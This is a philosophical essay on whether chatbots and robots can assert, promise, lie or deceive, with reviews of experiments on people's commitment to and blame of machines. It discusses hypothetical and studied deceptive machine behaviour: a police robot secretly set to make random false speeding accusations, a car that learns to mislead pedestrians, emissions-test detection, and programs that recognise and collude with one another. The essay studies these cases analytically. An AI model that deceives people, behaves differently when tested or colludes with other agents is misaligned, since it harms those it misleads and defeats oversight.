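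Philosophers usually distinguish assertions from signals by the speaker's intentions. Green and Michel weaken this requirement by replacing intentions with objectives, which they think a system could have without being conscious. They would say a machine believes that a marble is in a bowl if it has an internal representation with that content, treats the representation as describing the world, can tell marbles from dice and cumquats, and can infer that the marble is not in a cup. An objective is a representation of how the world should be that passes similar tests.

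They also argue that someone can speak on another's behalf without having Grice's nested intentions. In one example, a clerk at the Missouri tax department writes to a man who has paid $1,234 but owed $1,432. She need not care whether he recognises her intentions. Her letter still counts as an assertion that he owes $198, because the state has authorised her to write for it and the demand follows from the state's tax rules.

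Green and Michel then imagine two machines that write or speak for the authorities. Traffic I photographs a car doing 100 km/h where the limit is 80 and posts the driver a demand for 50 euros. It signals that the driver owes the money, but they doubt that it asserts this, since it has nothing that qualifies as an objective. RobotCop patrols the hard shoulder, follows the traffic and the weather, stops drivers, asks about their circumstances and chooses between a warning and a fine of up to 20 euros. They think that beliefs and objectives would best explain such behaviour, and that RobotCop would therefore make assertions on behalf of the police. They claim that engineers could build such a machine, not that anyone has.

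One might object that authorisation alone enables the machine to assert, in which case the police could appoint a rubber stamp to make assertions for them. Green and Michel reply that appointment is enough only for acts that depend on special conventions, such as pronouncing a couple married, and that asserting and warning do not depend on them. The difference between RobotCop and Traffic I must then lie in RobotCop's beliefs and objectives, and a sceptic will deny that it has any. However, anyone who receives a demand from either machine learns the same kind of thing and can take a dispute to the same authority.

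### Having something to lose

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, propose two requirements for a system to make assertions. Its outputs must have a descriptive function, which means roughly that they are supposed to be true or informative, and the agents it deals with must be able to sanction it.

Whether a language model meets the first requirement depends on its training. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) explains that the first stage of training produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Given "The museum closes at", it has been trained only to supply a likely time. Developers then train it further on sample conversations and on answers that people have ranked. Butlin and Viebahn hold that the base model fails the first requirement, but that a model trained further for correctness, or for keeping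 to its sources, may meet it. Millière and Buckner likewise deny that a model's initial training in predicting tokens shows that predicting tokens is all it does.

Williams and Bayne divide the requirement of sanction into three parts. Hearers must keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker must be sensitive to this, and losing credibility must be bad for the speaker. People can keep track of how often a chatbot is right, and training on their ratings may make it sensitive to their judgement. Butlin and Viebahn deny that today's chatbots meet the last condition. They draw a comparison with a thermometer that has a button for users to press when it gives a wrong reading. After enough presses, the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. It responds to its users' loss of confidence, but nobody would say that the button punishes it or that its readings are assertions. Butlin and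 Viebahn suggest that a system would probably have to be conscious or care about something to have interests that a loss of credibility could damage.

Butlin and Viebahn require only that a speaker be capable of suffering a sanction. A dying man who tells his family where he buried some money meets this requirement because he was capable of that all his life, even though he too has little to lose if they stop believing him. Williams and Bayne make the better reply that the thermometer lacks much more than interests. It cannot explain or defend its readings, or switch from reporting the temperature to asking a question or telling a story. If engineers gave it all these abilities, it would be less obvious that it asserted nothing.

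The visitor might also point out that people will stop trusting the museum if its chatbot keeps giving wrong closing times. The museum's credibility is then at stake, though this does not make the chatbot open to sanction.

### Causes, intentions and respect

Tiehen's argument that language models cannot assert rests on a problem about learning causes, which he illustrates with the Spanish city of Murcia. Church records from 1600 to 1836 show that the chance of rain on any day was 71% higher when the church had held prayers for rain in the previous month. The economists who studied the records think that drought explains both, since it made people pray and tended to end in rain. But someone who knew only the correlation could not tell whether praying would help bring rain. Following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, Tiehen holds that no system can learn what causes what from correlations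 unless it starts with some causal assumptions, and that standard language models start with none. Since he thinks that understanding minds is a matter of understanding causes, he concludes that the models cannot intend to produce a belief in a hearer.

Tiehen leaves open whether models can have other intentions, and he allows that engineers could build causal assumptions into a system. But models may have more to learn from than he supposes. Their training text contains people's explanations as well as records of which events occurred together, and an article about Murcia may say that the prayers made no difference. During later training, a model also produces its own answers, and the training procedure adjusts it according to how people rate them. This is more like praying and seeing whether it rains than like reading the church records. Tiehen could answer that the procedure uses these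 results to change the model, and that the model need not understand them.

Williams and Bayne question whether assertion requires as much as Grice claimed. Adults in ordinary conversation often seem to rely on crude cues about what others know, so his account may be too demanding even for people. They accept that in 2024 the models' reasoning about other minds was brittle at best.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that a model's sentences do not mean anything. Suppose Sita sees a cricket bat caught in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Most people would still judge what she said to be false, which suggests that her intention determined which kind of bat her sentence was about. Intentions also determine whose conventions apply to a word such as "boot", which means footwear in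 Canada but can also mean part of a car in Britain. If a model has no such intentions, nothing determines what its sentences mean, so it has asserted nothing.

A chatbot's user often supplies what is missing. The visitor's question settled which museum the answer was about, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye acknowledge that a model's words may draw on a prompt in this way. Leighton's *Do LLMs Speak?* gives a more general reply. If someone absent-mindedly scribbles "It's raining" without meaning to communicate, a passer-by who finds the note can still decide to take an umbrella. Maps and diagrams have no intentions either, but people can check whether they are correct. Leighton does not conclude that models are full speakers, because although they respond to norms, for example by correcting themselves when a user objects, they do not own their claims as commitments for which others can hold them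 to account. The chatbot's answer could therefore be meaningful and false without being the chatbot's assertion.

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, argues on moral grounds that language models cannot assert. A cooperative speaker has what he calls discursive respect, a disposition to give proper weight to what the hearer wants from the conversation and to act accordingly. Anyone who receives this respect in a cooperative activity ought to return it, because otherwise he is free riding. Almotahari maintains that people owe language models no such respect, and he infers that the models have none for people and so cannot be cooperative speakers. Assertion in his sense requires an ability to cooperate, because it means passing on knowledge the way people do when a conversation goes as it should.

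This argument moves from what people owe machines to what machines are like, but we normally find out what something is like before deciding how to treat it. A chatbot that asks a visitor whether she is coming on a weekday or a Sunday does seem disposed to take account of what she wants to know. Almotahari has to explain why this is not respect, or accept that the visitor owes the chatbot something in return.

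Almotahari also considers Freiman and Miller, who ask why an airport announcement should be an assertion when an employee makes it but not when a computer does, given that passengers learn the same thing from it in the same way. Some would call the computer's version a "quasi-assertion". Almotahari replies that if quasi-assertion depends on cooperation, machines cannot do that either, and if it does not, it is a fundamentally different way of passing on knowledge from assertion. But an employee who despised the passengers would still tell them which gate to go to, and it is hard to see what difference his unused ability to cooperate makes to a passenger who only wants to find her plane.

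### A wider concept, or a graded one

Some philosophers would rather change the theory of assertion than exclude machines. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) describe Lucie, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because a neural network called SmartCredit has given her a score of 550. They find it natural to say that SmartCredit says her credit score is low. Williams and Bayne report that Cappelen and Dever suspect existing theories of assertion are "parochial" and depend on incidental features of human communication. They predict that theorists who set these features aside would arrive at a notion of assertion that fits machines.

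Williams and Bayne object that Cappelen and Dever neither develop this broader theory nor show that it is better than the existing ones. It is also unclear where the abstraction should stop. When Lucie asks what in her history counted against her, the bank can only point to millions of calculations. If something can assert that she is a bad risk even though no one can give a reason or respond to a challenge, a thermometer can probably assert that it is cold.

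Williams and Bayne prefer to treat assertion as a matter of degree. They think that chatbots should be taken seriously as speakers because they are meant partly to inform, seem to switch between stating, asking and pretending, and often defend or retract what they have said. They also think that each of the usual objections has some force. They compare chatbots to a toddler who, when asked what she did today, answers "Zoo!" without fully grasping what a zoo is, what her father already knows or what follows if she is wrong. Williams and Bayne call this proto-assertion, which is to assertion roughly what toddling is to walking, and they think that chatbots do something similar. They do not claim that chatbots and toddlers fall short of assertion in the same ways.

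The abilities involved seem to come in degrees. A person blind from birth, for example, can understand a good deal about red. Williams and Bayne also cite experiments on two models from Meta's Llama family. Researchers found patterns in the models' internal activity that tracked whether a statement was true. When they shifted the activity along these patterns, the models treated false statements as true, or true ones as false. This is some evidence that the models had belief-like states that affected their output.

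Green and Michel, however, doubt that anything can be a speech act "in part". Someone either has a bet on a horse or does not, no matter how confused he is about the odds. Williams and Bayne could reply that the bettor's abilities come in degrees even if the bet does not. Describing abilities this way works well for a child who is still learning, but it is less helpful to the museum visitor. She can accept that the chatbot half understood her question, but she still needs to know whether anyone owes her a correction.

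Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, treats conversation with a chatbot as make-believe. Users pretend that the program is a character who can speak, much as children pretend that a cardboard box is a fire engine. This explains why the exchange feels like a conversation even though only the user has said anything. Williams and Bayne object that Mallory's view allows no deep difference between a chatbot and a pocket calculator, which would only be a less convincing prop. The visitor would probably object that she was not playing. She relied on the chatbot's answer to plan her afternoon, whereas children do not rely on the box to put out fires.

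### Speaking for the maker or the user

It may be simpler to say that the museum told her, using the chatbot. The philosopher Philip Nickel compares talking machines with an eight-year-old girl whose father sends her to a shop for flour. The girl does the talking, but her father is responsible for what she asks for. Similarly, a firm that installs a program to answer its customers and vouches for the answers seems responsible for what the program tells them.

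Williams and Bayne raise two difficulties for the proxy view. When someone asks a general-purpose chatbot a question, nobody has decided on the answer or agreed to endorse it, so there is no obvious counterpart to the father. They take the second difficulty from Butlin and Viebahn. A person who reads out someone else's script asserts nothing herself. A spokeswoman who can choose her own words does make assertions about what her employer thinks, but she needs understanding to do so. If a chatbot is like the reader, the proxy view leaves out how much the chatbot contributes. If it is like the spokeswoman, the question of what the chatbot understands remains.

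A fixed program can be a conduit even if it talks very well. Ned Block imagined a machine that holds intelligent conversations by looking up each reply in a vast table of possible exchanges. If people had filled in the table, the machine would only be delivering replies they had written in advance. Millière and Buckner point out that language models, by contrast, reproduce some passages from their training text word for word but also produce sentences that appear nowhere in it. With a learned policy, the machine may not be delivering any author's words.

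Löhr thinks that the proxy view leaves some promises and assertions with nobody to answer for them. In one of his examples, a digital assistant tells a user in Amsterdam that a film starts at 8 p.m., which is true only in Hong Kong. When he complains, it apologises and promises to be more careful. A friend who said these things would have owed it to him in particular to be right about the film and to take more care. Löhr contrasts this with a lift that has learned to adapt to an office building's traffic and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, and one could put it down to bad luck. A false statement or a broken promise, however, seems to call for someone who answers to the person who heard it. Löhr would rather broaden responsibility to include the assistant than conclude that it does not speak.

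The gap may be narrower than he suggests. Philosophers usually say that nobody is to blame for an event that nobody could control or foresee. But someone can owe a correction without being to blame. The guide who misremembered the closing time in good faith should still tell the visitor the right time. Likewise, if the museum invited visitors to rely on the chatbot, it can owe her a correction even though nobody there could have predicted the chatbot's answer. An institution can become answerable in this way for a program it does not fully control.

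There is still a gap when nobody has taken responsibility for what a model says. Someone might download a free model, run it on her own computer and ask it when the museum closes. The developers have never seen the question and have not vouched for the answer. The only other person who could be responsible is the user, but she can't have told herself something she didn't know. The most natural conclusion is that nobody told her anything and that she consulted an unreliable instrument. This is harder to accept for a promise than for a closing time, because she may have made plans that depend on the model doing something later.

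Apologies are even harder to delegate to a proxy. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025) hold that making a morally serious apology requires linguistic agency, and that the apology matters only if whoever makes it also has moral agency. Green and Michel argue that a sincere apology expresses regret, and that there is something it is like to feel regret, so a machine without experiences could only apologise insincerely. The museum can apologise for its chatbot's mistake, but any regret would be its staff's.

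### Lying, and deceiving without lying

On the usual definition, a speaker lies if she asserts something she believes is false, intending to deceive. Green and Michel use a broader definition, on which a speaker lies if she asserts something she does not believe, whether or not she means to deceive anyone. A witness who is afraid of a gang may swear that he saw nothing, even though the whole court has watched a film of him looking on. He does not expect to deceive anyone, so he lies only on the broader definition. The same is true of a dealer who says that a boat has never leaked when he has no idea whether it has, because he believes neither that the claim is true nor that it is false.

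The second difference is awkward for anyone who thinks that a machine without beliefs can assert. Such a machine would never believe what it asserted, so on the broader definition all its assertions would be lies, even the true ones. Green and Michel avoid this result for RobotCop by attributing beliefs to it. Those who treat a machine purely as a proxy could instead judge its sincerity by what the person or firm behind it believes.

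A sceptic could also argue that machines cannot assert because anything that can assert can lie, lying is immoral, and machines cannot do anything immoral. Green and Michel reply that there could be assertion without a moral rule against lying, just as there could be traffic without traffic laws. People might follow only a rule of good conversation, such as Grice's maxim not to say what you believe to be false. A machine could break that rule without doing anything immoral.

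On either definition, lying requires an assertion, so a system that cannot assert cannot lie, though it may still deceive. In his lectures on ethics, Immanuel Kant described a man who packs his bags so that onlookers will think he is going on a journey. They draw that conclusion, but in Kant's view he has not lied, because he has declared nothing and they have no right to demand a declaration.

Householders do much the same when they leave a lamp on a timer while they are away. The lamp comes on at seven every evening, and a passing burglar concludes that someone is at home. The timer follows an entirely fixed program and neither asserts nor believes anything. The householders deceive the burglar with it, as the man deceived his neighbours with his luggage.

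Conduct, like words, can be used to lie when people share a code that gives it a meaning. If the guests at a boarding house always told the landlady they were leaving by putting their bags in the hall, a guest who put his there and stayed would have told her something false. The sexton would likewise have told Paul Revere something false by hanging the wrong number of lanterns. Drivers and pedestrians have no such code for braking, so when a driverless car slows down and then speeds up, nobody has lied to the pedestrian. She may still have been deceived if somebody designed the car to mislead her.

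### Deception that nobody intends

Female *Photuris* fireflies imitate the flashes that females of another genus, *Photinus*, use to answer their males. When a male approaches, the *Photuris* female eats him. Biologists call this deception, although nobody supposes that she intends him to believe anything.

Skyrms's account of deception was meant to cover such cases. In his view, a signal misinforms if it raises the probability of something false or lowers the probability of something true. It deceives if the sender sends such signals systematically and they benefit the sender while harming the receiver.

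Suppose that before a male firefly flashes, there is a 9% chance that a female of his own kind is in the next bush, a 1% chance that a predator is there and a 90% chance that neither is. Only a female of his kind or a predator would answer his flash, so once he sees an answer, the chances are 90% for a mate and 10% for a predator. If the predator answered, her signal misinformed him, because it raised the probability of an absent mate from 9% to 90%. But by the same test, a real mate's answer would also misinform him, because it would raise the probability of an absent predator from 1% to 10%. If only signals that lower the probability of the truth counted as misinformation, the predator's answer would not count, because it made the presence of a predator more likely.

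The benefit condition still distinguishes the two females, since only one gains at the male's expense. But the definition of misinformation no longer identifies what the predator does wrong as a signaller. The philosophers Don Fallis and Peter Lewis, among others, have argued that Skyrms's formal analysis is seriously flawed.

Marc Artiga and Cédric Paternotte propose instead that deception depends on function and need not benefit the deceiver. Green and Michel's mutant frog benefits when a snake mistakes it for a poisonous one, but on their account it does not yet deceive, because it has bright skin only because it inherited the colour from poisonous ancestors. If its harmless descendants multiplied because snakes kept making the mistake, misleading snakes would become part of the colour's function.

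Designers can directly give a fixed program the function of misinforming. Volkswagen built cars that detected emissions tests and masked their exhaust emissions during them. The engineers included this behaviour because it would mislead the testers, so it had that function from the start. The car gained nothing from it, so the behaviour meets Skyrms's condition only if the company counts as the sender, and the company intended the deception anyway. For fixed programs, then, the functional account usually identifies the same deceivers as the traditional account.

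The accounts differ more over learned policies. A driverless car might learn, from training that rewards short journeys, to speed up slightly as it approaches a crossing. Pedestrians step back because they conclude that it won't stop for them, although it would have braked if they had stepped out. If training strengthened the habit because pedestrians drew this false conclusion, the habit has the function of misinforming them, even if nobody at the firm knew of it. There is no deceiver on the traditional account, while on the functional account the car deceives as fireflies do, without being at fault. The firm would be at fault if it discovered the habit and left it in place.

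### When the programmer knew and the program did not

To show that RobotCop could lie, Green and Michel imagine that engineers have given it a further instruction. When a driver denies speeding, RobotCop replies 25% of the time that its radar measured her at 10 km/h over the limit, whether or not this is true and whether or not RobotCop believes it. It does this rarely and at random so that nobody quickly notices. Green and Michel mention that people in surveys are prepared to say that machines lie, but other cases with the same reply call for different answers about whether the machine is lying.

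| How the false statement arises | What the robot's record shows | What the engineer knows | Who deceives the driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The engineer programs the robot to disregard its record** | She kept to the limit | The robot will accuse some innocent drivers | The engineer, and perhaps the robot |
| **The engineer secretly sets the radar to read too high** | She was speeding | The reading is wrong | The engineer |
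| **The radar develops a fault** | She was speeding | Nothing of the fault | Nobody |

When the engineer tampers with the radar, the robot passes on a falsehood that agrees with everything it has stored, like an employee whose manager has given him false figures. When the engineer programs it to disregard its record, the robot's statement conflicts with that record. If the record is a belief and the statement an assertion, the robot lies on the broader definition, but it lies on the usual definition only if it also aims to deceive the person it addresses. Someone who denies that the robot has beliefs or makes assertions will hold that any liar must be one of the people involved.

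The engineer, the most obvious candidate for the liar, has never heard of this driver. Some drivers who deny speeding were speeding, so he does not believe that the robot's statement about her is false. He does not believe it is true either, which would make him a liar on the broader definition if he had asserted it, but the robot speaks for the police rather than for him.

If the chief of police ordered the instruction, the police lie to the driver through the robot. Green and Michel similarly say that a clerk who alters a taxpayer's figures lies on the state's behalf. If the chief knew nothing, it is more reasonable to say that the police accused the driver falsely but in good faith than that they never accused her. One could argue that they never did, because they authorised the robot to accuse only people who had been speeding. But then no organisation would ever be responsible for a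 false statement made on its behalf, including a clerk's honest mistake about a tax bill.

In that case the police made the assertion, and only the engineer knew that it might be false. Nobody both made the assertion and disbelieved it, so nobody lied to the driver, although the engineer deceived both her and the police. He resembles Kant's traveller, who arranged for others to reach a false conclusion without declaring anything. But the traveller's neighbours had no right to a declaration from him, whereas a driver whom the police accuse is entitled to a true one from them.

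## Experiments on whether people treat machines as committed or as lying

If RobotCop accused a driver of speeding when she had kept to the limit, she would probably say that the robot had lied to her. If enough drivers said so, we would know that English speakers apply the word "lie" to robots, and perhaps that they expect robots to be honest. We still wouldn't know whether the robot believed something different from what it said, just as people saying that the sun rises doesn't show that the sun is what moves.

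People's judgements may matter more for commitment because, on Scanlon's principles, what someone owes depends partly on what others expect and rely on. Experiments can measure both expectations and reliance. They can also show whether people react to a machine as they would to a person, provided we know how they react to a person.

### Habits and silences between people

Michael and Salice used their story of Polly and Pam to suggest that habit and effort strengthen a sense of commitment. Bonalumi, Isella and Michael tested similar ideas online in *Cueing implicit commitment*. Participants imagined that they and Pam had spent every afternoon break on a fifth-floor balcony for three years, without ever agreeing to, and that one day Pam didn't come. The participant had been climbing up from a first-floor office in one version, and had an office around the corner in the other. Participants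 rated from 0 to 5 how far they agreed that Pam owed them an apology, and how annoyed they would be.

Another experiment varied whether the habit had lasted three years or three days and asked whether Pam owed an explanation. The researchers then repeated both experiments with new stories. The table gives the average ratings, with the version meant to create more commitment first.

| Participants | What varied | Owed an apology or explanation | Annoyed |
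|---|---|---|---|
| **260** | Effort | 2.38 and 1.87 (0.37) | 2.28 and 1.94 (0.26) |
| **200** | Effort, new story | 2.56 and 1.79 (0.54) | 2.50 and 1.68 (0.61) |
| **196** | Length of habit | 3.13 and 2.10 (0.73) | 3.03 and 1.87 (0.86) |
| **191** | Length of habit, new story | 2.29 and 1.39 (0.62) | 1.93 and 1.29 (0.45) |

The figure in brackets is the effect size, which is the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread of the answers. Psychologists usually call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

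Effort and habit raised the ratings every time, but even the higher averages were mostly close to the middle of the scale. Bonalumi and colleagues conclude that people treat implicit commitment as a matter of degree. The participants might instead have thought that Pam either had a commitment or didn't, and been unsure which, as people are about a coin toss they haven't seen.

Participants in the effort experiments were also asked how long they would wait, in Pam's place, for a phone to charge so that they could send a message. The other person's effort clearly affected what participants thought Pam owed, but it made no statistically significant difference to how long they said they would wait.

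Bonalumi, Michael and Heintz (2021), in *Perceiving commitments*, asked whether silence could commit someone. In their first story, Ashley wants to pick Beth up at seven for a trip, but Beth insists on nine. Beth later changes her mind and sends a message that she will be ready at seven. Depending on the version, Ashley replies that she will come at seven, reads the message without replying (and Beth can see that she has read it), or never receives it. In all three versions, Ashley sleeps in and arrives at nine.

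The researchers ranked the answers of all 364 participants from mildest to harshest. The average rank was 233 when Ashley had given her word, 213 when she had read the message in silence and 110 when it had never reached her. The first two did not differ significantly. The pattern was similar among 123 participants given a story about colleagues, and among 238 given a photo story in which the characters made eye contact. A fourth study, with 81 participants, found no clear difference between silence and ignorance, but more than a quarter of them had misunderstood who knew what.

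These results fit Scanlon's account better than the view that commitment needs a promise or a conventional gesture, but they don't show that common knowledge is what matters. If Ashley never received the message, she came at the time Beth had last asked for and did nothing wrong. Participants may have condemned the silent Ashley simply because she knew Beth was waiting, whether or not Beth knew that she knew.

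In her thesis, Bonalumi reports that people did not hold speakers accountable for breaking a promise, even an explicit one, if nobody had relied on it. This counts against Gilbert's claim about the friends who agreed to say "Bip" and "Bop", at least as a description of ordinary judgement. But people may feel bound by a promise that others would not blame them for breaking. Mischkowski, Stone and Stremitzer (2019) found in *Promises, Expectations, and Social Cooperation* that people feel a duty to keep their promises whether or not the other party expects them to, and that they also dislike disappointing expectations, wherever those come from.

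People even infer commitment from coordination alone. The review *Turning on the we-mode* describes experiments in which participants watched videos of two people doing a task together. Participants expected closely coordinated pairs to be better at resisting temptations to stop. An observer might get the same impression from two closely coordinated programs, even if neither could be tempted.

### Making an effort for a robot

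Székely, Powell and colleagues, in *The Perception of a Robot Partner's Effort Elicits a Sense of Commitment*, used a version of the computer game Snake. The participant steered the snake left and right while a partner steered it up and down to collect apples. The apples appeared more and more slowly, and the participant decided when to end each round. The researchers told participants that their partner was iCub, a humanoid robot in Genoa, and showed them videos of it practising. Before each round, the robot supposedly had to solve a captcha, a puzzle that involves reading distorted characters. Easy captchas had three characters and hard ones had twelve.

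The researchers analysed results from 26 participants, who played about 13% longer after a hard captcha than after an easy one, averaging 83.5 and 74.0 seconds. The effect size was 0.54, but it compares each person's play under the two conditions, so it is not comparable with the figures for Pam. The researchers also left out six people, possibly the most committed of all, because they played such long rounds that they completed too few in an hour.

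Hard captchas also kept participants waiting for 16 to 20 seconds, compared with 4 to 8 for easy ones. Someone who has waited longer might play longer to make the wait worthwhile. An earlier experiment by Székely and Michael makes this explanation less likely. Participants played the same game but were told, truthfully, that their partner was an algorithm, and the partner's apparent effort then had no significant effect. Still, a significant result in one experiment and a non-significant result in another do not prove that people respond differently to robots and algorithms. An experiment that randomly assigned people to a robot or an algorithm would be more convincing.

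In *A Humanoid Robot's Effortful Adaptation Boosts Partners' Commitment*, Vignolo, Powell and colleagues had 35 people each take turns teaching with an iCub robot in the same room. The robot demonstrated a sequence of five movements. If the participant got it wrong, the robot showed it again, either patiently, taking 39% longer, or in a rush, taking 25% less time. The participant then taught the robot a word by drawing its letters in the air, and the robot usually asked to see the word again. The researchers measured how much people slowed down for this second drawing. Everyone worked with the patient robot in one half of the experiment and the rushing robot in the other. The table shows the average change in speed, so a more negative number means people slowed down more.

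| Order | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| **Rushing robot, then patient robot** | −23.7 | −14.8 |
| **Patient robot, then rushing robot** | −18.7 | −2.3 |

The robot's patience made no significant difference overall, but changes in its patience did. People went on slowing down if the robot became more patient, though less than before, and almost stopped doing so if it began to rush. The title's "boosts" is therefore too strong, since people's effort lasted when the robot's increased and faded when the robot's declined. Participants' answers about how long they would wait for the robot if it were late for a concert hardly changed.

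Both experiments measured a person's commitment to a robot. They are not evidence that the robot was committed to the person, and they do not show that people thought they owed the robot anything. In *Feeling committed to a robot*, Powell and Michael describe an engineer, Giuliana, who is about to go home when she sees a colleague, Sam, struggling with outdated software. She may feel committed to helping him without believing she is obligated to, and Powell and Michael think she might feel the same if Sam were a robot.

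People can also feel indebted to a particular machine, even one without a humanlike body. Hot Air's *No mercy for robots?* (2013), citing an NPR story, describes an experiment by Clifford Nass in which people did more of a boring colour-matching task for a computer that had helped them than for another computer in the room. If the first computer had been unhelpful, they did more for the other one. This resembles a directed obligation, but someone can return a favour without thinking that the other party could have demanded it.

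### Whether people say that robots lie

For *Can a robot lie?*, Kneer (2020) recruited 399 people online and analysed answers from the 333 who passed his checks. They read about Ken, a hotel receptionist who was either an experienced employee or an advanced robot. When a guest asks to see the manager, Ken says she isn't in the hotel, although he thinks she is in her office and does not want to be disturbed. His statement is false in one version but true in the other, where the manager has just gone out without his knowledge.

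The table shows the percentage of participants who agreed with each statement about Ken. Kneer reports the figures for lying, and the others follow from the coefficients of his statistical models.

| | Human, false claim | Robot, false claim | Human, true claim | Robot, true claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ken lied** | 92 | 92 | 75 | 64 |
| **Ken intended to deceive the guest** | 83 | 85 | 97 | 78 |
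| **Ken actually deceived the guest** | 98 | 97 | 16 | 18 |

Most participants thought that Ken could lie by saying something true, which fits the usual definition of lying. They also blamed the robot about as much as the human. Kneer concludes that people apply the concept of lying to robots just as they do to humans. This is convincing for false claims. For true claims, participants were less willing to attribute an intention to deceive to the robot (78%) than to the human (97%). Kneer thinks this difference matters little, but it is the largest between the two agents in the table.

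A bigger limitation is that participants were told that Ken "knows" and "thinks" things, even when he was a robot, and that the robot could make its own decisions, so they did not have to judge whether a robot could have beliefs. The result shows that most people will call it a lie if a robot says something it believes is false, but not that they would think a robot they met at a hotel had such a belief.

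*Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021), a later study, reports that people attributed a guilty mind equally to individual humans, groups and artificial agents. It also mentions the idea that we understand artificial agents as we do fictional characters. Someone can say that Sherlock Holmes knew who the murderer was without thinking that Holmes existed, and Kneer's participants may have answered in the same way.

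That explanation is less plausible for people who lose money. The University of Washington's *robots fighting wars could be blamed for mistakes on the battlefield* (2012) describes an experiment in which students could win $20 by finding at least seven objects in a scavenger hunt. They all found enough, but a humanoid robot called Robovie insisted that they had found only five. Most of them argued with it, and some accused it of lying or cheating. In interviews, 65% said that the robot was at least partly to blame. Live Science's *Humans Willing to Blame Robots for Causing Harm* reports that the 40 students held Robovie less accountable than a human but more accountable than a vending machine.

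Kneer found no such difference in blame between robot and human. One possible reason is that each of his participants rated only one version of Ken, so someone who gave the robot 5 out of 7 might have meant that this was a lot of blame for a robot. Another is that the students in the Robovie study had to decide for themselves whether the robot was lying or had miscounted, whereas Kneer told his participants what Ken believed.

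### Chatbots and crossings

Tang and colleagues examined the promises that language models make. They report offers such as "want me to draft it?" separately from promises, and they do not count a promise in an email the model drafts for the user as the model's own. These distinctions are sensible, but users may draw them differently.

*Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) puts an agent in a simulated workplace chat where it has promised someone that it will do something, and a later message may cancel the promise. The other person's replies are scripted for four situations, including one in which the promise still binds the agent and one in which it no longer does. Because the researchers decided in advance whether the promise still held, they can test whether an agent follows their view of commitment, but not whether real colleagues would share that view.

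To find out, researchers could adapt the story of Ashley and Beth by replacing Ashley with a chatbot that either says it will send a reminder or shows the request as read and says nothing. Participants would then say whether they blamed the chatbot, the company or themselves for the missing reminder.

Research on pedestrians is similarly hard to interpret. Pedestrians respond to braking, but someone may cross in front of a bus that is pulling into a stop without thinking that the driver has offered her anything. To find out whether pedestrians take braking as an offer or only use it to predict that the vehicle will stop, researchers would have to ask them what they thought they were owed.

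Suppose two cars brake in the same way, one for a waiting pedestrian and the other for a parked van just past the crossing, and both speed up as she steps out. If she treats braking only as evidence of what a car will do, she should have much the same complaint against each. If she treats it as an offer, she should feel let down by the first car in a way she doesn't by the second. The results of *Perceiving commitments* suggest that her reaction would also depend on whether she thought the car had detected her. Beth could see that Ashley had read her message, but a driverless car may not show that it has detected a pedestrian.

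### Whether treating conduct as a commitment makes it one

A nod at an auction is a bid because everyone there treats it as one, and no further fact about nods could show that they were all mistaken. One could argue that commitment works the same way. On this view, if people generally rely on a machine's conduct, object when it changes and blame the machine, then the machine is committed, whatever goes on inside it.

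The snake game is a difficult case for this argument. Participants behaved as if they and the iCub were playing together, but a simple program was moving the snake and there were no captchas to solve. If treating the iCub as a partner made it one, it was a partner in a game it wasn't playing. A defender could reply that the researchers had misled the participants, and that only the judgements of well-informed people count. But well-informed people would want to know whether the machine understands anything and can answer for what it does, so a survey could not replace the arguments about those questions.

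People also blame objects, as when the man felt that his phone had betrayed him. The students' judgements of Robovie are better evidence than an outburst like that, because the students gave them in interviews and distinguished the robot from a vending machine. Even so, a student who blamed the robot for denying her the $20 prize would have had to ask the researchers for the money, since she could not expect the robot to pay.

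Kneer holds that ordinary psychology, not sophisticated theory, determines how we view and judge robots. But he worries that if people blame robots for lying, they may judge the humans who use them, for example in political smear campaigns, to be less blameworthy than they are. This worry makes sense only if people can be wrong about who deserves blame, in which case they can also be wrong about the robot.

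People's reactions to a machine can still affect what the firm behind it owes them. Powell and Michael suggest that a shop's robot could give a customer a sense of commitment so that he doesn't walk out while it looks for a sweater. They also warn that such feelings could make people follow a robot against their own interests, and cite an experiment in which people followed a robot during a fire evacuation after watching it make navigation errors. A firm that designs a robot to inspire a sense of commitment can foresee that some people will follow it when they shouldn't. The principle of loss prevention would then require the firm to take reasonable steps to protect them, even if the robot owes them nothing.

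## Experiments with programs that coordinate through their moves alone

People who play a game with a robot may bring a sense of commitment to it, but when two programs play each other, anything like an agreement has to come from the programs or the people who made them. Researchers have run such games with fixed programs, programs that learn by trial and error, and language models, whose training text includes a great deal about how people cooperate and compete.

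### Tit-for-tat and accidents

Tit-for-tat won both of Axelrod's original tournaments. Two copies of it cooperate in every round, and each would respond to a defection by defecting in the next round, so they look much like two parties enforcing an agreement. The resemblance is weaker when one of them makes a mistake.

Suppose two copies of tit-for-tat, A and B, are cooperating in one of the noisy tournaments when A defects by accident. In the next round, B copies the defection while A copies B's earlier cooperation. They then keep taking turns to defect, so each alternates between scoring 5 and 0, an average of 2.5 instead of 3. Another accident may restore cooperation, but it may also leave both of them defecting and scoring 1. Random players average 2.25, and Rogers and colleagues note that the two copies' scores soon approach theirs.

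If two people had an agreement and one defected by accident, that person could explain and the other could let it pass. Tit-for-tat responds only to the other player's last move, so it treats an accident like a breach. Other fixed programs forgive by rule. Generous tit-for-tat leaves about a third of defections unpunished. Slany and Kienreich's OmegaTitForTat, presented in *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, counts how long the players have been taking turns defecting and then cooperates out of turn to break the pattern. Mathieu and Delahaye (2017) observe that new strategies regularly outperform tit-for-tat. But even the forgiving programs respond only to the pattern of moves and have no way to determine why the other player defected.

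### How the Southampton programs recognised one another

The Southampton programs avoided the problem by not relying on retaliation among themselves. Grossman (2004), in *New Tack Wins Prisoner's Dilemma*, reported that the group had entered 60 programs, which recognised one another by their first five to ten moves. The group's own paper describes four teams of 28 players each, or 112 in total. Slany and Kienreich, who entered rival programs, also counted 112 Southampton programs among the 223 entries.

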